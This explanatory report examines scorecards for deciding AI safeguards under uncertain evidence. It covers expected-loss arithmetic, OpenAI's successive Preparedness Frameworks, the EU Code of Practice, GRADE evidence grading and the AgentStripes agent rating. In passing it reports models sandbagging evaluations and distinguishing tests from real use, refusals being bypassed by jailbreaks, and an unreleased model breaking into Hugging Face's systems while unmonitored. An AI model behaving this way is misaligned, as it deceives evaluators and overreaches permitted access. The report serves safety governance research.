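# Structured scorecards for AI safeguard decisions under uncertain evidence and risk

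## What is a safeguard scorecard, and what decision does it serve?

A safeguard scorecard is a fixed template that people fill in before they decide how to guard against harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or size of that harm, such as restricting access, monitoring, training a model to refuse certain requests, or delaying release. For every case, the scorecard records the quality of the evidence, the signs of dangerous ability, the remaining uncertainty, and the severity and reversibility of the possible harm. Some templates also include a rule that turns these entries into a decision.

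The decision usually has to come before anyone knows how dangerous the system is. Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar choice by the company, which held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

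Developers often make this choice without proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To rule this out, a developer needs enough evidence that a model lies below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The companies acted because they could not show that their models were below the threshold, even though they had not shown that the models were above it.

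Buyers face the same decision with less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products, and it must consider whether the agent might scheme (covertly pursue aims of its own). Such a buyer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models. Public bodies also have a timing problem, because models improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not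 work and waiting may leave people unprotected.

More testing before release would help, but only up to a point. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that in experiments some models have performed below their real ability during evaluations. A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly in use. In one study, models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, even though their benchmark scores were close to those of more reliable models.

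### Two errors and who pays for them

Whoever decides can go wrong by imposing safeguards that the system did not need, or by leaving out safeguards that it did need.

Unneeded safeguards waste money and time, and they keep a useful system from people who would have benefited. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. A company that delays a model for further tests also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. When a needed safeguard is missing, much of the harm it would have prevented falls on people who had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, since the company pays for safeguards while third parties suffer the harm if they are missing, and legal liability is still unclear.

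The first error is also hard to learn from. An unneeded safeguard often looks the same from outside as a successful one, because nothing bad happens in either case. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that organisations which cannot say whether their evidence is sufficient default to either deploying too much and accepting unmeasured risk, or investing too little and forgoing unmeasured benefits.

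### An invented case

This report uses one example throughout, with invented facts and numbers. A developer is about to offer a model over the internet. The model may be able to help attackers break into computer systems. The developer can restrict access to vetted customers, which costs 20 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). If the model has the dangerous capability and the developer releases it without restriction, the harm is 1,000. Restriction prevents 80% of that harm, so 200 remains.

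| | The model lacks the capability | The model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restricted access | 20 | 20 + 200 = 220 |

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. The expected loss of an option is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, plus here the cost of the safeguard. Unrestricted release has an expected loss of 1,000*p*. Restricted access has an expected loss of 20 + 200*p*. Restriction is the cheaper option when

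20 + 200*p* < 1,000*p*, or 800*p* > 20, or *p* > 20/800 = 2.5%.

If the probability that the model is dangerous is 1%, the expected loss is 10 from unrestricted release and 22 from restriction. At 10%, the losses are 100 and 40. An unneeded restriction adds a loss of 20, while failing to restrict a dangerous model adds 780 (1,000 instead of 220), which is 39 times as much. The developer should therefore restrict the model unless it thinks the model is at least 39 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Being 95% sure that the model is harmless is not enough, because those odds are only 19 to 1.

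That calculation includes everyone's losses. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm. If the model is dangerous, restriction then saves the developer 80 instead of 800, so its break-even probability rises to 20/80, or 25%. For any probability of danger between 2.5% and 25%, restriction is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

The case is simpler than real ones. Harm is certain once a dangerous model is released, and there is no option to wait and test further. The probability that the model is dangerous is left open, and the evidence about it is poor. The developer ran one internal test suite, which found no dangerous capability, but the testers made little effort to draw the capability out, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

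Testing effort matters because what a model can do depends on how people use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists as a common element the intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. The invented developer did not meet that standard, so its negative result could come from a harmless model or from a dangerous one that it tested with too little effort. The scorecard has to help decide whether that result brings the probability below 2.5%.

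### The five entries

A capability indicator is a test result or other observation that assessors take as a sign that a model can do something dangerous. Whether that ability leads to harm also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack and how well the targets are defended. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone cannot measure risk, because risk in the safety standards combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

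The second half of that combination is severity, which is how large the harm would be if it happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The invented harm, at one billion dollars, would fall far short of that threshold but would still be serious for most of its victims.

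Reversibility is how far anyone can later undo a decision or the harm that follows from it. OpenAI applies a version of this when it chooses which capabilities to track most closely, since one of its criteria is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a scorecard for companies that buy AI agents, applies the idea to individual tools. It recommends labelling each tool an agent can use by its reversibility and the severity of its side effects before testing starts, because a read-only search and a payment are not equivalent actions.

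Uncertainty is the range of answers that the evidence leaves open. Two assessors may both put the probability of a capability at 2%, but one is confident that it lies between 1% and 3%, while the other cannot rule out 15%. The second assessor has more reason to run another test and to keep a safety margin, which is a distance below the limit of acceptable risk that allows for errors in the assessment.

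The last entry is the evidence grade, a rating of how far the evidence for another entry deserves trust. Filled in for the invented case, the scorecard might look like this:

| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Capability indicator | One test suite, no dangerous capability found |
| Evidence grade | Low: little effort to draw the capability out, no outside repeat |
| Uncertainty | High: the result does not separate a harmless model from a poorly tested one |
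| Severity | 1,000 if the model is dangerous and unrestricted |
| Reversibility | Mixed: the developer can restrict access later, but cannot undo attacks that have already succeeded |

Folding the evidence grade into a single risk score hides information that the decision depends on. A "low risk" label may mean that good tests found nothing or that nobody looked properly. Averaging "nothing found" with "poor evidence" into "medium risk" misdescribes both, because weak evidence is not itself a sign of danger.

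Srivastava and Sah illustrate the distinction with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and monitors it for drift. Hospital B let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. On this account, confidence is a property of the evidence rather than the system, so only hospital A can defend a confident decision to keep using the model.

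However, raters who score each dimension separately may not judge each one independently. When panels rated vendors for *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, the scores had an alpha of 0.98 across dimensions, where values near 1 mean that the ratings rise and fall together. The paper lists this as a possible halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score, though good vendors may really be good at everything. It proposes separate evidence for each dimension, separate panels and a random order of rating.

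Words such as "low" and "high" form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Numbers can be ordinal too. For example, an NVIDIA framework summarised by Bengio and colleagues sorts models into five risk levels, from MR1 to MR5, and the highest requires approval from an independent committee. MR4 is worse than MR2, but the labels don't show that it is twice as bad. Renaming the levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would keep their order but could change which of two systems has the higher average. A system with ratings of 1 and 4 has a lower average than a system with two 3s (2.5 against 3), but under the new names the 4 becomes a 10 and the first system has the higher average (5.5 against 3). Dollar amounts do have meaningful ratios. $800 is forty times $20, which is why the invented case has a break-even. Ratings such as "severity 4" and "cost 2" could not give one, because dividing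 one by the other would produce a meaningless number.

### Record, discussion aid or rule

The same template can serve different purposes. The most modest is to record reasons, so that a reviewer can later see what the deciders knew and why they went ahead. Risk management standards already require organisations to record and review their assessments, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules for advanced AI, including the European Union's, require companies to give their reasons for deployment. But a record can be complete even if nobody in charge understands it. Barrett and colleagues worry that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork now produce safety documents like this. They propose a statement in which the decision-maker shows an ability to explain, challenge and revise the safety argument. They have devised tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so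 it is not known whether the remedy works.

A scorecard can also be an aid to discussion, informing people who remain free to decide against what it suggests. OpenAI works roughly this way. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This freedom lets people consider facts the scorecard leaves out, but it also lets them rationalize ignoring a bad entry when a launch date is near.

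The most ambitious use of a scorecard is as a rule that computes the decision, such as "restrict if the probability exceeds 2.5%". Srivastava and Sah give a general form, in which an action is taken only if confidence that the evidence warrants it exceeds a threshold. The organisation sets the threshold beforehand, based on the stakes and on how much worse one error would be than the other. Srivastava and Sah give no method for measuring this confidence, which is a different quantity from the probability *p*. The result also depends on which action has to be warranted. In the invented case, the evidence is too weak to warrant either action, so the developer restricts if unrestricted release needs the warrant and releases if restriction needs it. The formula is the same both times, and the outcome depends on where the organisation has placed the burden of proof. Other rules add up weighted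 scores or use a gate, a condition that can decide the outcome regardless of the other entries.

Supporters of scorecards expect them to make decisions more consistent across cases and to let outsiders hold decision-makers to account. Critics expect false precision, in which arbitrary numbers look like measurements and suggest more exact knowledge than the evidence supports.

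## What do developers and regulators record before they decide?

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with a template it called a Scorecard. It replaced that version in 2025, added a second framework for regulators in 2026, and then announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Its explanations for some of these changes give an idea of which parts of a scorecard cause trouble in practice.

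### OpenAI's Scorecard of 2023

The Scorecard covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running with little human help. Staff were to rate the model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once before any mitigation (OpenAI's word for a safeguard) and once with the mitigations in place.

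In cybersecurity, a model reached medium if it made attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. It reached high if it could, without human help, find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. It reached critical if it could find and exploit weaknesses across all software, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

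OpenAI would release a model only if its risk level after mitigation was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that level was high or lower. A high level before mitigation also required the company to tighten its security, since anyone who stole the model could run it without the mitigations. One bad category was enough to trigger these rules. OpenAI could not release a model that was still high for cyberattacks after mitigation, even if it was low for weapons, persuasion and autonomy and averaging the four would have made it look fairly safe.

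A Preparedness team was to run the tests, keep the Scorecard current and report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the Scorecard's evaluations.

OpenAI called the levels "risk" levels but defined them by what a model could do. Its description of the Scorecard has no entry for how likely an attempted attack was or how good the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group was responsible for judging the strength of the evidence, outside the template.

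The second level had a worse problem, because OpenAI planned to measure it by rerunning the same tests on the model with its mitigations in place. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test made of them, so its level falls. But the model still has the ability, and a user can reach it by getting round the refusals (a "jailbreak"). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the method "totally inadequate" for this reason, and OpenAI described the method as flawed when it dropped it in 2025.

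### The two reports of 2025

The April 2025 version replaced the Scorecard with two written reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on the safeguards. OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in how it did the work, and kept High and Critical as capability thresholds.

Before either report comes a decision about which dangers to follow at all. OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria:

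- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be large enough to meet the company's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

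OpenAI considers reversibility when it chooses which categories of risk to include, and it chose biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It has no entry for reversibility when it assesses a particular model. It handles severity in much the same way, by describing possible harms for the whole category. This saves work, but two cyber models can receive the same treatment even when the damage from one would be far easier to undo.

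The measurability requirement is odd because it excludes serious capabilities from full tracking if they are hard to test. OpenAI puts some of these in a second group, the Research Categories, where the framework lists only "potential" responses. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. The listed response is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have done. Assuming an upper bound is a way of scoring uncertainty, and it would also suit many models that aren't sandbagging.

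A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It is rated Critical if it opens a route with no precedent, and safeguards must then cover development as well. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its framework required it to halt further development until it had. The company reached that point with its Astra model in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

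The first report, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score beforehand that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The report also notes anything that should change how readers interpret the results. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies by outsiders. The group considers the preset scores but doesn't have to follow them, because its finding also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

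The second report, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards meant to prevent each one. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any limitations in the information. For misuse by customers, OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim: that the model resists attempts to draw out the dangerous ability, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Restricting the invented model to vetted customers would rely on the third claim.

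How well a safeguard works can decide whether it is worth having. The invented restriction prevents 80% of the harm, which gave a break-even probability of 2.5%. If it prevented only half, restricted access would have an expected loss of 20 + 500*p*, and it would pay only when

20 + 500*p* < 1,000*p*, or *p* > 20/500 = 4%.

A developer who puts the danger at 3% should restrict in the first case but not in the second. So the 80% figure needs evidence as much as the capability does, and someone has to say how much is enough.

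OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Its staff choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it, and the safeguards together must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording would fit any dangerous capability, and that without a stated level of assurance the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection seems right, because a Safeguards Report could describe every safeguard accurately and still leave a reader unable to tell whether they had passed. The post does find the framework's structure more sensible than that of the 2023 version, and it welcomes the new attention to models that might cause harm inside the company.

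### Who can overrule the result

In the 2025 version, OpenAI does not name the team that compiles the reports. In 2023, it gave this work to the Preparedness team. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* reported the team's disbanding in July 2026, and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

The reviewers are not independent of the people they advise. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and also makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot hold up a decision, though the board can reverse one. In 2025, OpenAI weakened its promise of outside audits by committing to bring in third parties only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing. According to the forum post, the new wording is more honest because OpenAI had ignored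 the old promise.

Competitors' actions can also change the result. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. There is a case for this. Suppose a rival already offers an unrestricted model as dangerous as the invented one. Attackers whom the developer turns away use the rival's model instead, so restriction prevents only 10% of the harm. Restricted access then has an expected loss of 20 + 900*p*, and it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20/100, or 20%. At a probability of 10%, where the safeguard was clearly worthwhile before, it no longer is.

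The rival can make the same calculation. Each company can then cite the other's release as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, and the total harm grows even though each step looked reasonable. OpenAI tries to prevent this by setting conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition slows a race to the bottom, but two companies could both believe they meet it.

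### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026. A month earlier, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The lack of monitoring then made the underestimate harder to notice. A capability entry is meant to prevent this kind of error.

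eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the new version as in preparation and gives no publication date. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early November. The company's own list of safety announcements, OpenAI's *Safety*, has no new Preparedness Framework among its entries from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI was also still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated its GPT-6 Cyber model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

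In late September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and mentions an unfinished framework that would codify the practice. The company has changed some of its procedures without waiting for the framework.

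Then on 18 November OpenAI set out review steps for the whole life of a model. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in closed-off computer environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and later to external deployment, where customers use it. Before each new stage, a safety review checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it is about to get. The invented developer makes only one decision, just before release. If its model attacked outside systems during testing, as OpenAI's did, that decision would come too late.

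### What European regulators ask for

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood and severity categories) or a probability distribution, and may use words instead of numbers.

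These formats record different information. Two assessors might both put the danger at 2%, with one fairly sure and the other unable to rule out 15%. They would probably give the risk the same score, such as "moderate", and put it in the same matrix cell. Only the probability distribution would show that they disagree, and a signatory does not have to supply one.

The Code makes up for some of this by requiring a safety margin. Signatories must leave room for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, for later improvements in that ability, and for safeguards that people get around. The Code does not fix the size of the margin. If the invented developer thought the true probability could be twice its estimate, it might restrict access once the estimate reached 1.25% instead of 2.5%, but another developer could choose a much smaller margin and still claim to have left one.

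Signatories must also write down why they consider the risks acceptable, and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This may be the most useful requirement of the Code, because it gives later readers something to check. The invented developer would find its reasoning hard to defend once it had to write that it considers its model safe because one test suite found no dangerous capability, and that this would no longer hold if somebody tested the model with better tools.

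### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules, and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last category resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped a year earlier, but it has no levels. OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

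The other three categories have tiers from 1 to 3. In cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat much of the wording of High and Critical, so the new numbers mostly rename old thresholds. The severity threshold changed far more, since the new framework counts harm from a single incident that involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The hypothetical $1 billion harm is right at the new threshold, but it might not count if the damage came from many separate attacks.

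OpenAI also comes closer here to stating what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. As a safety margin, it says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It adds that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. For example, a model that cannot exploit a simple, well-known flaw is unlikely to defeat a well-defended system, but one that can exploit the flaw may still be unable to defeat such a system.

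OpenAI's three templates would treat the invented model differently. Its single test suite found nothing, so under the 2023 Scorecard its cyber level would have been medium or lower and it would have passed the gate. The developer would have broken OpenAI's rule that testers should try for the worst case they know of, but the Scorecard had no entry that would show this. Under the 2025 version, the Capabilities Report could include a note about the weak testing, and the Safety Advisory Group could accept the result or ask for a deep dive. If the developer followed the precaution that OpenAI describes in 2026, it would treat the model as dangerous and restrict it. OpenAI says it has taken that precaution but does not promise to take it every time.

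| | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability indicator | A level in each of four categories | Test results against scores set beforehand | A tier in three of four categories |
| Evidence grade | None; the advisory group weighs the evidence | None; notes on how to read the results | None; test quality enters an overall judgement |
| Uncertainty | No entry; tests aim at the worst known case | No entry; OpenAI treats results as a lower bound | Safety margin of no stated size |
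| Severity | Part of the reasoning behind each level | Set for the whole category | Estimated, with probability, in three categories |
| Reversibility | No entry | Set for the whole category | No entry |
| Who fills it in | Preparedness team | OpenAI staff, no team named | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | The same | The same |
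| What follows | Release at medium or lower, development at high or lower | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |

None of the three has a separate evidence grade, although all of them leave room for somebody to consider how good the tests were.

A completed record also goes out of date. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI updates its Model Report, which contains the assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training or a serious incident could be the cause. For its most capable models, the company also checks every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if it considers the model similarly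 safe or safer under the Code's own test. The first exception depends on someone having checked the model's abilities, because new tools can draw more out of an unchanged model. For the same reason, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those Anthropic had already introduced in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards.

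The same rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, a finding of inadequate safeguards required a pause. Now the same finding can lead to a pause or to continued development, depending on how far behind competitors are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the change makes the outcome harder to predict from the record, and outsiders can't easily check who is ahead or by how much.

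Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company must show in a safety case review that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before it releases the model externally. The company also sets alert thresholds for its tests, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The value of this safety margin depends on how quickly models improve between rounds of tests.

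### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published a graded assessment of twelve company frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how companies identify risks, how they analyse and evaluate them, how they treat them, and how they govern the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

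SaferAI found that companies generally failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, or to name the capability at which they would pause development. It also found that they lacked standards of proof for their safeguards. The same complaint in the forum post was about OpenAI alone, but SaferAI's finding suggests it applies to much of the industry.

SaferAI's assessment is itself a scorecard, so the same questions apply to it. Its percentages add up marks for very different things, so a good mark for governance can make up for a poor one on safeguards. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that a framework is twice as protective as one with 15%. Different weights could also change the companies' ranking. SaferAI grades what companies have written down, so a company could raise its mark just by promising more. The marks for individual criteria are probably more useful than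 the totals, because readers can see from them which promise is missing.

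## How is the quality of the evidence graded?

Medicine has had a separate grade for evidence for about twenty years, but OpenAI's templates lack one. Writers of treatment guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that a working group of clinicians and researchers began to develop in 2000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) explains the method, and the group is now replacing the handbook chapter by chapter with an online book.

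### GRADE, step by step

A guideline panel first decides which patients the guideline will cover, which treatments to compare and which outcomes matter to those patients. Raters then grade the evidence for each outcome separately, across all the studies that measured it, because one trial can provide good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. For example, knowing which patients received the treatment may affect doctors' judgement of who has had a stroke, but it will hardly affect their count of who has died.

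The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, where researchers only watch what happens to people who did or did not get a treatment, starts at low, because the two groups may have differed from the beginning. Some non-randomised designs are exceptions. Expert opinion has no level. Schünemann and colleagues treat it as an interpretation of evidence and ask raters to find out what evidence the expert is relying on.

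Raters then look for five reasons to trust the evidence less:

- The studies have flaws that could bias the result, such as many patients dropping out.
- The studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- The evidence is indirect. A trial that measured bone density, for example, gives only indirect evidence about fractures.
- The estimate is imprecise, often because few patients had the outcome.
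- Researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

A serious problem lowers the grade by one level and a very serious one by two, according to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a training document from a network that reviews medical research. Several minor problems can together lower it by one level. The lowest possible grade is "very low".

Reviewers can also rate evidence up for three reasons, which mostly help observational studies. The effect may be very large, it may grow with the dose, or the likely biases may all shrink the measured effect, so the true effect is probably larger.

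| Final grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a single randomised trial that tested whether an allergy treatment prevents asthma in children. The researchers did not describe how they randomised the children, did not blind anyone, and lost track of 21% of the participants. For these flaws, the quality of the evidence drops two levels, from high to low.

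Schünemann and colleagues insist that GRADE is "not a quantitative system", although it looks like arithmetic. When there are slight but not serious doubts about bias, consistency and precision, one rater could reasonably leave the grade at high while another lowers it to moderate. The handbook advises raters to choose one grade and record that it was a close call. Training seems to make the ratings more reliable, but Schünemann and colleagues think the main benefit of GRADE is that raters have to state their judgements, so that others can dispute them.

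When a decision depends on several outcomes, the overall grade is usually the lowest grade among the critical outcomes, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. An AI developer who followed this rule could not offset a poor cyber test with thorough weapons tests.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

A GRADE panel separately judges how strongly to recommend a treatment. The working group supplies further templates for this. Good evidence does not always lead to a strong recommendation. Several trials have shown that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of people with one type of advanced lung cancer by a few months. The evidence is high quality, but a panel may recommend the treatment only weakly because it is unpleasant and many patients might refuse it.

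Panels should generally avoid strong recommendations when the evidence is weak, but Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, lists five exceptions. They appear in a table in *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, published by MAGICapp, a software tool for writing guidelines.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A life-threatening condition, and a treatment that may help | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, with evidence only from seasonal influenza | For the treatment |
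| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung disease | Against the treatment |
| Benefits seem similar, and one option is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early stomach lymphoma | For the safer or cheaper option |
| Benefits are known to be similar, and one option may be riskier | Newer blood thinners for women planning a pregnancy | Against the riskier option |
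| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, which may help the cancer spread | Against the treatment |

In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

The invented developer could use this table to defend either choice. If unrestricted release is the "treatment", the last row applies, and the developer should not release. But if restriction is the treatment, it has a certain loss of 20 and an uncertain benefit, so the second row applies, and the developer should not restrict. Comparing the regret from each mistake is a better guide than deciding which option to call the treatment. Restricting a harmless model loses 20, while releasing a dangerous one loses 780 more than necessary. This difference is a good reason to restrict on weak evidence, unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below the 2.5% break-even point.

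Guideline panels may have little experience with the exception for possible catastrophic harm. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a set of national guidelines, found 57 cases in which one of the five exceptions could justify a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Of these, 36 concerned life-threatening conditions, and none concerned possible catastrophic harm.

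### AgentStripes: a rating and how it is known

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar separation to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out with tools. Each assessment places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes".

Three language models act as judges and rate 40 "capabilities" from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Each capability's score is the median of the three ratings. Most of the capabilities are protections rather than dangerous abilities. For example, one prevents runs from continuing indefinitely, and another requires a person's approval before actions with real-world effects. The evidence level depends on where the supporting evidence came from, and the judges do not choose it.

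| Level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests that the assessor ran | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

(Code earns 0.90 instead of 0.70 for three capabilities where there is nothing to run, such as having a way to report security problems.)

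A capability with rating *r* and evidence credit *e* contributes (*r*/3) × *e* to the score. A strong protection that the developer has only described can therefore score slightly higher (3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50) than an adequate one that is visible in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47). Naik and colleagues are aware of this, and they report the ratings and evidence levels next to the score.

They then average the contributions, with a weight of 3 for high-severity capabilities, 2 for medium-severity ones and 1 for low-severity ones. This gives a score out of 100, and every 12.5 points earns a stripe.

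Three gates can limit an agent to fewer stripes than its score allows. An agent gets no stripes if it lacks a basic feature, such as documentation of its purpose. It gets at most one if any of its main safety protections is less than adequate, and at most two unless somebody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. Stripes three and four require at least the developer's own runs, five and six require a rerunnable test suite or the assessor's tests, and the seventh requires independent tests. In a made-up example from Naik and colleagues, an agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but receives two because all the evidence about its safety behaviours comes from documents and code.

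Naik and colleagues chose the credit for each type of evidence themselves, without outside experts or data on how often each type misleads. A credit of 0.70 for ratings based on code therefore doesn't mean that those ratings turn out to be right 70% of the time. They call the credits an ordinal convention, which ranks types of evidence by the strength of the check behind them. However, their formula multiplies the credits, which treats the distances between them as meaningful.

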